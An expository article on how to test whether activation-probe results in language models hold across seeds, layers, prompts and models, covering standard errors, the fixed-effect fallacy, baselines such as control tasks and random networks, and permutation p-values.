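# Testing whether activation probe results hold across seeds, layers, prompts and models

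## What a probe result claims and what it can vary with

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing the text. The property can be a word's part of speech, the tone of a review or the truth of a statement. Training the probe does not change the network. If a very simple probe predicts the property well for new texts, the network's internal numbers contain information about that property, or about something correlated with it, in a form that is easy to extract.

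Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, trace probing to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an earlier method from neuroscience in which a linear classifier decodes from a brain scan what information the brain represents at a given moment. A brain scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time, but a researcher can copy every number out of an artificial network exactly. Keller and Eisenmann also suggest that the operator of a language model could use a probe for truth to filter out lies or invented facts.

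A probe study often reports one main result, such as 94% accuracy. That result comes from one network, one layer, one set of texts with particular wording and one training run of the probe. How broad a claim it supports depends on which of these could vary without changing the accuracy much.

### From a sentence to a score

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for truth. She writes a few thousand statements such as "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is in Norway" and labels each one 1 for true or 0 for false. The network she studies, called the subject model, is a language model, trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. It first splits each statement into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. (In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness".) It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors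 through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vectors based on the surrounding text. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both animals and sports, then lose the animal features in later layers if "baseball" appeared earlier in the passage.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. BERT-Base, an early language model from Google, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a sentence of eight tokens produces 96 activations. A probe typically uses only one of them. Researchers commonly choose the last token, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's vector can draw on the whole statement. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) uses that position throughout. So does *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from a model's training data to its outputs, using texts that consist of a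 question followed by a right or wrong answer.

Write h for the activation. A linear probe consists of a weight θ for each number in h, plus a constant b, and its score is a weighted sum:

score = θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + … + θ_d·h_d + b

Logistic regression, a standard way to find the weights, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts θ and b until the true statements in the training set get high probabilities and the false ones low. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced a simpler method, the mass-mean probe, in which θ is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Both probes are linear only in the sense that a flat surface divides the space of activations into a "true" side and a "false" side.

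Next the researcher scores statements outside the training set. She can compute the accuracy, which is the fraction that fall on the right side of the threshold, or the AUROC, which is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so raising every score by the same amount can lower the accuracy but doesn't change the AUROC.

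Finally, a probe result can vary with the layer. *LUMOS* fits a separate logistic regression at every layer, compares their AUROCs on a development set (items kept separate from the test set for making such choices) and applies the best one to the test set. Probes for truth tend to do best in the middle layers of the network. Keller and Eisenmann report that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler predicted truth with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, after some preprocessing of the activations. The test set consisted of unambiguous truths and lies.

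### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

Researchers use four statistical terms when they ask whether a probe score would hold up if the study were repeated. The standard error of a score is its standard deviation over many repeats of the study. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeats. For an average, it extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The bootstrap estimates a standard error without a formula. Researchers draw a new dataset of the same size from the observed one, with replacement, and recompute the score. They do this a thousand times and take the standard deviation of the scores.

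Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) give an example of the first three in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, though with a model's answers rather than a probe. They showed GPT-4 lists of ten fruits and asked how many times "mango" appeared. It was right in 445 of 500 trials, or 89.0%. The standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11/500), about 1.4 percentage points, which gives an interval of roughly ±2.7 points. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, GPT-4 was right in 483 of 500 trials, or 96.6%. If the two wordings had the same success rate, a gap that large would occur about six times in a million (p = 0.000006).

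So the interval of ±2.7 points was correct for new lists but badly wrong for new wordings. Ball and colleagues describe such an interval as a lower bound on the margin of error, because the formula includes only the randomness from the choice of lists. A bootstrap over the 500 trials would have had the same problem, since a bootstrap captures only the variation in what it resamples, which here would have been the lists.

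GPT-4 is now several generations old, and how much probe scores change with prompt wording needs to be measured separately. But a probe score's margin of error also covers only the factors that varied in its calculation.

### Six things that can differ between two studies

For a probe score, the main candidates are these.

| Source of variation | What a second study might have instead | Cost of one more value |
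|---|---|---|
| Items | Other statements of the same kind | One run of the subject model over a short text |
| Prompts | Another template, instruction or question around the same statements | A pass over the items again |
| Probe seed | Other starting weights for the probe, another split into training and test items, or both | Little: the activations already exist |
| Layer | Activations from another depth of the same network | Little: one run computes all layers |
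| Training seed | The same subject model, trained again from other starting weights and in another data order | A complete training run |
| Model family | A model with another architecture, training data or recipe | A download, if the developer publishes the weights |

The last column largely explains why a study may have thousands of items but only one checkpoint (a saved state of a network's weights). Adding items takes almost no compute, while training with another seed took a lot even for BERT-Base. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) retrained it 25 times in *The MultiBERTs*, and each run took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

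Not every source of variation matters for every probe. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so its starting weights make almost no difference and the probe seed matters only through how the data is split. A mass-mean probe has no starting weights. Some studies have a seventh source, which is random sampling from the subject model. The wrong answers in *LUMOS* come from the subject model's own output where possible, and they would change between runs if the model sampled its words at random. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with one generation per prompt, variation from sampling looks like an effect of the prompt.

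Two sources of variation can also change together. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) probes every layer of a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model, from three developers, on four datasets. At the best layer, the probes reach an accuracy of at least 0.80 on all the natural-language datasets. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the curve over layers looks nearly the same for a linear probe as for a small neural network. This agreement across developers is useful, but with one checkpoint per family, we can't tell whether a gap between Llama and Qwen comes from the training recipe or from chance variation in a single training run, because the two models differ in both.

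### One checkpoint, one recipe, or language models in general

Sellam and colleagues distinguish claims about a single checkpoint from claims about the procedure that produced it, meaning the architecture, training data, initialization method and training objective. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, the same procedure can produce many different checkpoints. An experiment on one checkpoint therefore supports a claim about that checkpoint, but it is only a sample of size one for a claim about the procedure.

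Probing papers make claims of different breadth. The narrowest is "A linear probe at layer 12 of this checkpoint separates these statements, in this template", which the experiment almost establishes by itself. "This checkpoint represents truth linearly" also covers other statements and wordings. "Models trained this way represent truth linearly" has to be tested on other training seeds. *The Geometry of Truth* combines probes, visualisations and causal experiments to reach a broader conclusion, that language models of sufficient scale compute the truth of true/false statements and represent it linearly. This claim is not limited to particular checkpoints and includes models that did not exist in 2023.

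Keller and Eisenmann make a similar inference. They conclude from the probing results of Bürger and colleagues that when a language model gives a wrong answer, it has sometimes computed the correct answer in its middle layers and lost or overridden it later. This may be true, but their conclusion is about LLMs in general, and the only figure they give is for one layer of one small model on unambiguous statements.

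The narrow claim is sometimes enough. A company that wants to monitor one deployed model can ignore variation across training seeds, because it doesn't need to know whether a retrained copy would behave the same way. Variation across prompts and items still matters, because the monitor has to work for new users and new phrasings. The claim therefore determines which of the six sources of variation count as uncertainty.

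### Nouns, verbs and the fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone probed a neural network. In his 1973 paper "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", the psycholinguist Herbert H. Clark criticized how his field did statistics on words. Ball and colleagues retell the paper's central thought experiment, which Clark took from a 1964 paper by Edmund Coleman.

Two experimenters can reach opposite conclusions about whether nouns or verbs are easier to spell, even if people are equally good at both in general. Experimenter A expects nouns to be easier. She picks some nouns and verbs at random, gives the same list to all her participants, and finds that they do better on the nouns, by a statistically significant margin. Experimenter B expects verbs to be easier, picks his own list, and finds the opposite, also significant. Both did the arithmetic correctly. Any short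 list of words slightly favors nouns or verbs by chance, so A's nouns really are easier than A's verbs, and testing a thousand more people on her list would confirm it. Both results are correct for the words tested, but neither holds for English nouns and verbs in general.

In statistical terms, A and B treated words as a fixed factor when their claims required a random one. A factor is fixed if the claim concerns only the tested values. It is random if those values stand for a larger population, so that another study could have used different ones. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the difference with two titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns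 than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, which requires an analysis that treats words as random. Of 100 imaging experiments that Westfall and colleagues reviewed, 63 needed such an analysis for their stimuli. They knew of no primary study that had modelled both participants and stimuli as random. Yarkoni later argued more broadly in *The generalizability crisis* that psychologists routinely treat participants as random but rarely do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they plainly mean to generalise over those too.

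A probe study with 10,000 statements, one template and one checkpoint has the same design as experimenter A's. The statements correspond to her participants, in that there are many of them and they are counted correctly, while the template and the checkpoint correspond to her word list.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), simulated experiments with no effect and found that, in extreme cases, tests with only one random factor could produce false positives at ten times the intended rate or more. Westfall and colleagues simulated brain-imaging studies with moderate variation between stimuli. Modelling that variation shrank the standardised effect (the estimate divided by its own uncertainty) by 17% in the mildest case and by 67% in the worst, which had the most participants and the fewest stimuli. Adding participants reduced the reported uncertainty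 but not the real uncertainty, which came from the stimuli.

However, treating a factor as random when it hardly varies makes a test too conservative. Forster and Dickinson found that tests that account for both participants and words become very conservative when the words differ little. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues, a random-stimulus analysis with only 16 stimuli reduced the effect by about 18% even when the stimuli did not differ at all, though the loss disappeared with 32. So a researcher who treats every factor as random loses statistical power, especially when she has few values of each factor.

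Which factors to treat as random is partly a matter of judgement. Ball and colleagues note that no simple procedure establishes that a variable is harmless, and that intuitions from human behaviour are a poor guide to language models. A workable rule is to treat a factor as random if another team, repeating the study in good faith from its stated claim, might use a different value. That team would surely write its own statements and almost surely its own template, and it might use another checkpoint, depending on the claim. Layers are different because researchers try them all and pick one instead of sampling at random, and that selection creates a separate problem. Even prompts are not truly a random sample. Five templates written by one author in one sitting resemble each other more than five drawn from all reasonable wordings would, so the spread between them will tend to understate the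 real spread.

### What more items can and cannot buy

Some arithmetic shows how much each source contributes. Suppose that the score on one item is the sum of a general mean, a shift that belongs to the model, a shift that belongs to the prompt and a remainder that belongs to the item. The shifts are independent random draws with standard deviations s_M, s_P and s_e. A researcher tests M models with P prompts each and N items in all, spread evenly over the combinations. In the overall average, the model shifts average out over M draws, the prompt shifts over P and the item remainders over N. The variance of an average of independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by their number, and the variances of independent parts add up. Hence

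variance of the mean score = s_M²/M + s_P²/P + s_e²/N

and the standard error is the square root. Each term shrinks only with its own count.

The formula is exact for averages over items, such as accuracy. AUROC compares pairs of items, so its item term has a different form, but it is also roughly inversely proportional to N. s_P is normally smaller when researchers retrain the probe for every prompt than when they use a single probe across all prompts, so papers should state which procedure they used. The formula also assumes new items for every combination of model and prompt. If the items are reused, the same ones are hard each time, so averaging across combinations removes less of the item variation.

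The sum leaves out interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. When Ball and colleagues raised the share of "mango" in a list from half to 70%, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 70.2% on lists of ten but rose from 12.4% to 19.0% on lists of thirty, so the effect of frequency depended on list length. In a probe study, one template may improve results for Llama and worsen them for Qwen. Such an interaction between models and prompts, with standard deviation s_MP, adds a term s_MP²/(M × P) to the sum. If items repeat across models or prompts, their interactions with items add analogous terms.

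Estimating an interaction takes more than one observation per combination of factors. *DEPART* (2026), which analyzes 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, includes a random term for each pair of factors (model with language, benchmark with language, benchmark with model) but none for all three at once. With a single score in each cell, a three-way effect can't be distinguished from noise. Likewise, a probe study that keeps one AUROC per model and prompt can't distinguish an interaction between models and prompts from noise unless the researcher goes back to the individual items.

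Interactions matter most when the claim is a comparison. If two probes are tested on the same models and prompts, a prompt that lowers both scores by 0.05 doesn't change the difference between them. The remaining uncertainty comes from how much the difference itself changes from prompt to prompt, so a comparison can be far more certain than either score or hardly more certain. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) starts with a basic model that gives each session and each item its own random level. If the conditions vary within sessions or items, it advises adding "random slopes", which let the effect under study vary as well.

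Now for some numbers, invented but not outlandish. Let the standard deviation be 0.04 between models, 0.10 between prompts and 0.40 between items. The last is what accuracy gives when a probe is right 80% of the time, since √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.40. A researcher can afford 10,000 forward passes, that is, 10,000 runs of a model over one text. If she spends them all on one model and one prompt, the variance is

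0.0016 + 0.0100 + 0.000016 = 0.011616

and the standard error is about 0.108. With four models, ten prompts and 250 items per combination, the same 10,000 passes give

0.0004 + 0.0010 + 0.000016 = 0.001416

and a standard error of about 0.038. Other divisions of the budget fall in between or do better.

| Models | Prompts | Test items per combination | Forward passes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
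| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 1 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 10 | 250 | 10,000 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 10 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 10,000 | 0.023 |

Prompts are the largest source of variation here, so adding prompts helps most, and adding three models while keeping a single prompt helps very little. The design in the fifth row uses a tenth of the computing and loses almost no precision. The passes are for testing only, and training the probe takes separate items. Reusing the same 250 items in all forty combinations would raise the 0.038 to 0.045 at worst. An interaction between models and prompts with a standard deviation of 0.06 would raise the 0.038 only to 0.039, but it would raise the single-model, single-prompt study's figure from 0.108 to 0.123, because that study averages the interaction over one combination instead of forty.

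If the claim concerns one deployed checkpoint, the model term disappears. The standard error is then 0.100 with one prompt and 0.032 with ten.

The researcher with one model and one prompt cannot estimate s_P or s_M, because her data contain no second prompt or model. The usual formula gives her a standard error of 0.40/√10,000 = 0.004, which is 27 times too small for a claim about models and prompts in general. Suppose the average over all models and prompts is exactly 0.80, and she uses this standard error to test whether it differs from 0.80. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, she will wrongly conclude that it differs about 94% of the time.

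A larger dataset would barely reduce the standard error, because the model and prompt terms add 0.0116 to the variance whatever N is. Using 10 million statements instead of 10,000 would lower the standard error from 0.1078 to 0.1077, while adding a second prompt and dividing the original 10,000 statements between the two would lower it to 0.081.

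## Choosing the baseline that a probe must beat

A standard error measures how precise a probe's score is. To decide whether the score supports her claim, a researcher also needs to know how high it would be if the claim were false. A null is a specific account of how the score could arise without the claimed effect, and a baseline is the score that null would produce. The choice of baseline matters because the same probe can beat one baseline by 50 points and tie with another.

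| Baseline | What the researcher does | Explanation that a clearly higher probe score counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Always predicts the commonest label | The classes differ in size |
| Shuffled labels | Deals the labels out again at random and retrains the probe | Activations and labels agree by luck |
| Control task | Gives each word, or other recurring unit, a fixed arbitrary label | The probe memorised a label for each word |
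| Input embeddings or text | Trains a classifier on the input before the first layer | The words alone reveal the property |
| Random weights | Probes the same architecture without its training | The architecture makes the property readable without any learning |

### Class sizes and the wording of the question

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested whether a model's activations just before it starts to answer predict what kind of answer will follow. Of 784 factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147. When separating refusals from wrong answers, a rule that always predicts "wrong" is right for 402 of the 549 questions, or 73.2%, so a probe with 75% accuracy would barely beat it. AUROC avoids this problem because a rule that gives every item the same score gets 0.5 whatever the class sizes. Kazei's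 best probe for refusals reached an AUROC of 0.944.

However, the majority rule does not use the question. All 147 refusals were responses to questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions name a year. A classifier without access to activations could therefore predict many of the refusals from the year. To test this kind of baseline, Kazei trained four classifiers on the prompt alone. One used TF-IDF, a method that counts words and gives rare ones more weight. The other three used numerical features of the text, and two of them also used the question's topic or its expected difficulty.

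The refusal probe beat the best of these four by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Probes predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct beat the best baseline by at most 3 points, which is within the variation between folds (the parts of the dataset used in turn as the test set). On obscure questions, the correctness probe did 2.5 points worse than the best prompt classifier. A small positive margin is weak evidence for a probe, because Kazei compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines, which slightly favours the probe when there is no signal.

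Comparing a probe with a text baseline can also shrink its apparent effect without removing it. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to tell which of ten emotions a short description expressed. The probe reached 63.6% at layer 11, against 10% for guessing, but a TF-IDF classifier reached 54.6%. Word counts therefore account for 44.6 of the 53.6 points above chance, and the activations add nine. With 800 test descriptions, nine points is well beyond sampling error, but it supports a much more modest claim than "six times better than chance".

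### Shuffled labels and the Monte Carlo p-value

To find out whether a score could be luck, a researcher can shuffle the labels among the items, retrain the probe and score it again. Shuffling keeps the activations, the class sizes and the type of probe, but breaks any link between an item's activation and its label. She repeats this B times and counts how many of the B null scores are at least as high as the observed one. The Monte Carlo p-value is

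p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one)/(B + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. If the null is true, the observed score is one more draw from the same distribution as the B null scores, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. It comes out highest with probability 1/(B + 1), among the top two with probability 2/(B + 1), and so on, and the formula gives exactly these probabilities. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21 = 0.048 with B = 20 and 1/101 = 0.0099 with B = 100. A larger B allows smaller p-values, but the test controls its false-alarm rate at any B.

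Without adding one to both the count of null scores that match or beat the probe's score and the total number of null scores, the p-value can produce too many false positives. Suppose a researcher draws 20 null scores, divides the count by 20 and calls anything up to 0.05 significant. She will accept a count of zero or one, which happens by luck in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5% of the time. She may also report a p-value of exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction for multiple tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, where about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect.

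*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the conditions under which the formula is exact. Roughly, every shuffle must differ from the original dataset and from the other shuffles in a way that affects the score. Researchers usually draw shuffles independently, so repeats can occur. Phipson and Smyth show that the formula then slightly overstates the p-value, which makes false positives less likely. The test also assumes that items are independent, so sentences from the same conversation need a different kind of shuffle.

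Shuffled labels are a weak baseline. If half of 1,000 held-out statements are true, the accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 percentage points. An accuracy of 55% is more than three standard deviations above that average. But a probe could reach 55% just because the word "Norway" happens to appear slightly more often in the false statements. A significant result shows that the activations are somehow related to the labels, and a classifier that counts words would often pass the same test.

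### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses memorisation. A probe for parts of speech could score well by recognising each word and remembering its usual tag, without using any grammatical information the network had computed. Shuffling the labels token by token cannot detect this, because the tag for "dog" would then vary between occurrences, leaving the probe no consistent tag to memorise.

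In a control task, the researcher instead assigns each distinct word a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word appears. If "dog" is assigned the adverb tag, it is tagged as an adverb in every sentence. The probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag, so it can only guess for words absent from its training data. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

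They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word vectors. On the first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and reached 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the arbitrary ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5. It had enough capacity to memorise nearly the whole vocabulary, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden units from 1,000 to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

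The same design can test for shortcuts other than words by assigning arbitrary labels to whatever the probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether inserting them into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early positions succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect something besides position. For statements like "Lima is in Peru", a control equivalent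 to the first would give each country a fixed random label.

Selectivity does not measure how much information the activations contain, though. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found that a neural-network probe on ELMo's word vectors scored higher on arbitrary tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Arbitrary tags can be easier to predict because they depend only on the word, while the real tag of "run" depends on the sentence. The vectors clearly contain information about parts of speech, even though selectivity here is −2.6. Voita and Titov instead compute how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe. By one of their two methods, real tags took 163,000 bits and arbitrary tags 267,000, because the real tags follow a simpler rule.

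*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its probe prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, and it reached 74.48% on arbitrary tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, would rank it worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests ranked it best. Activations contain word identity, and some make it easier to extract than others. Selectivity is therefore most useful for choosing between probes on the same activations, where word identity is equally accessible.

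### What the input already contains

A token's embedding is its vector before the first layer, and it is the same in every sentence. If a probe on embeddings does as well as a probe on layer 12, the first 12 layers have not made the property easier to read.

A baseline for a property of single words can use the word's own embedding, but a baseline for a property of whole statements should use the whole statement, for example through the average of its token embeddings or through word counts. A baseline that uses only the token the probe reads can be far too weak. Suppose a truth probe reads the last token and every statement ends in a full stop. The embedding of the full stop never varies, so the baseline will score exactly 50% on balanced data even if the other words give the answer away.

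Subtracting the baseline from the probe's score can also mislead, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe has to separate nouns from verbs in equal numbers. Nine words in ten are always one or the other, and the tenth depends on context. A baseline probe on the embeddings classifies the unambiguous words correctly and guesses the rest, so its accuracy is 90 + 5 = 95%. If a later layer encodes the part of speech of every ambiguous word but nothing about the others, a probe on that layer gets 10 + 45 = 55%. The difference is −40 points, although the layer contains the grammatical information that the embeddings lack.

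Their solution is to give the probe both vectors. Write B for the embedding, h for the activation and [B; h] for the two joined end to end. Then

conditional score = performance on [B; h] − performance on [B; 0]

where 0 is a vector of zeros that stands in for the missing activation. In the invented example this gives 100 − 95 = 5 points, which is the layer's real contribution. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, simple subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. The conditional score showed that only the part already available in the embeddings fades, while the part that depends on context persists much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave the same picture.

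Beating a text baseline cannot show that activations contain information about the text's properties that the text itself lacks, because the network computes the activations from the text. A powerful enough classifier on the text would match any probe. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to encryption, where an encrypted document has the same information about its topic as the original, but nobody without the key can use it. It is therefore usually fairer to compare classifiers of the same kind, such as a linear one on the input and a linear one on the activations. If the one on the activations does better, this can show that the network makes the property easier to extract.

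### The same architecture with random weights

Even an untrained network can make a property easier to extract. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) trained probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits. The random early layers reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%.

Voita and Titov measured the same effect in language. They kept ELMo's trained word vectors, replaced all the weights above them with random ones, and probed the first layer.

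| Task | Word vectors alone | Random layer on trained word vectors | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Semantic role (such as who did what) | 81.1% | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |

A random recurrent layer mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours in an arbitrary but fixed way. A probe can learn to use this mixture, for example by detecting that "the" came just before. The mixing accounts for about two-thirds of the trained layer's advantage over word vectors for parts of speech, but only about a sixth for types of phrase, where training matters much more. A researcher who compared the trained layer only with word vectors would attribute the whole advantage to training in both cases.

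Researchers also have to decide how much of the model to randomise. If they keep the trained embeddings, the baseline includes everything the model learned about individual words, and the comparison isolates what the later layers learned. If they randomise the embeddings too, the comparison covers all of training. Each token still has its own vector, so a probe can recognise words from its own training data. But it can't generalise from "great" to "superb", because their random vectors are no closer to each other than to that of an unrelated word.

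*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran a procedure for finding interpretable features on one randomly initialised copy each of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Mistral model. The random copies scored between 0.60 and 0.68 and the trained models between 0.76 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings, which survive a pass through random layers. The gap between random and trained models is large, but one random network per model is too few for a significance test, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/2.

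### Three probes against 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a test. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. The test runs the entire probing pipeline on many randomised copies of the network and inserts their scores into the Monte Carlo formula. The paper applies it to three well-known kinds of probe, with B = 100 and tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set.

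The first example is a probe that predicts whether a sentence from an IMDb film review is positive or negative, using BERT's activations averaged over the sentence's tokens. On 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a large margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the 100 random networks. This is probably because words such as "awful" indicate the sentiment, and the average over a random network's tokens still depends on which words occur.

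This is weaker evidence than it may seem that BERT's training adds no information about sentiment. In each fold, the probe trains on 900 sentences, and each BERT activation has 768 numbers. Without a strong penalty on large weights, a linear probe of that size can fit almost any labelling of 900 sentences, and this overfitting could hide a real advantage of the trained network. The paper also reports that the trained model's advantage grows in the later layers, although it never reaches significance.

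For parts of speech, the paper trained probes on BERT's activations for individual tokens in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier work. Only those layers beat the random networks, and they did so by a much smaller margin than they beat always choosing the most common tag.

The last experiment repeated earlier work showing that a linear probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations for its name. Some researchers take this as a sign that such models represent the world. The paper used pythia-160m, a small language model, and measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain. For this null, unlike those in its other experiments, the paper randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings fixed.

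The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones from early on, and exceeded them by about 25 standard deviations at the end. Much of the geographic information was therefore already in the name embeddings before any layer had processed them, and the later layers added more. The 0.45 reflects training rather than the architecture alone, because the embeddings are learned. If the paper had randomised them as well, the baseline would probably have been much lower and the trained model's advantage larger.

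The figure of 25 standard deviations is easy to misread because the unit is the spread between random networks, which can be tiny. If their R² had a standard deviation of 0.004, for example, 25 standard deviations would be a gain of 0.10. With 100 random networks, the p-value would be 0.0099 whether the gap was 5 standard deviations or 25. Papers should therefore report the raw difference in R² alongside the p-value and the number of standard deviations. The paper tested only one trained network, so its result applies only to that checkpoint.

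### Information can be present without an advantage, and unused despite one

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding from its second experiment that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the tokens and survives a pass through random layers, so a probe on a trained layer can do no better than one on a random layer even if the trained layer contains all of it.

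Hewitt and Liang's linear part-of-speech probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network that used ELMo's word vectors. But its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Word identity was harder to extract from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied more on other information to reach about the same accuracy. Someone who compared only the accuracies could miss this difference and conclude that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

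A probe can beat a random-network baseline even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. The geography probe predicts coordinates better from pythia-160m's last layers than from those of a random network, but the model might never use those coordinates to answer a question about distances. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and observe what the model does.

Kazei did this for refusals. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B's activations along the probe's direction could make every wrong answer begin like a refusal, so the direction affects the output. But only about a third of these answers became actual refusals. Kazei then forced the model to begin with the same opening words without changing its activations, and again about a third became refusals. The direction therefore seems to control little beyond how the answer begins. The probe's 7.4-point margin over the prompt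 classifiers could not have shown this.

The right baseline depends on the claim. A company that wants to predict refusals needs to know whether the probe beats a simple classifier trained on the prompt text, and can skip the comparison with a random network. A researcher who claims that training produced a representation of geography should compare her probe with one trained on a randomly initialized network. If she claims that the representation is in the layers, that network should keep the trained model's embeddings and randomize only the layers.

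### Cost and exploratory work

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such tests don't take too much computing, because they require no retraining of the subject model, shuffled labels can reuse stored activations, and 20 null draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05. This is convincing for small models. The sentiment experiment needs 100,000 forward passes for its random networks (1,000 sentences through each of 100), which is little computation for BERT but a lot for a model a thousand times larger. Using 20 random networks instead of 100 cuts the computation by four-fifths, but the trained network must then beat all 20 to reach significance.

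The paper also lists random rotations of the activations among the nulls that take little compute, but they don't work for most linear probes, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same predictions. The standard penalty depends only on the overall size of the weights, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so the score stays the same unless the researcher rescales each dimension separately before fitting the probe. Rotation is a useful null for claims about individual neurons, since it mixes the values of different neurons.

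Another objection is that strict testing would stifle exploration. For this reason, the paper exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. That seems right for a researcher who is browsing layers and concepts for something interesting. But the exemption no longer applies once she reports a finding as a property of the model. She can then fix the layer and the probe's settings and run the test once, on statements she didn't use in the search.

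## Handling tokens, turns and items that are not independent

The standard errors and permutation tests described so far assume that items are independent, which is often untrue in probe studies. For example, a researcher who probes every token of a 500-token story gets 500 activations from only one story.

Data points in a probing dataset depend on each other in three common ways. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations because the network computes them from almost the same text. Successive turns of a conversation resemble each other because each message responds to the one before. Items can also share a template, a fact or a source, even if they are far apart in the dataset. "Lima is in Peru" and "Peru contains Lima" state the same fact, and ten sentences from one news article share a subject and a style.

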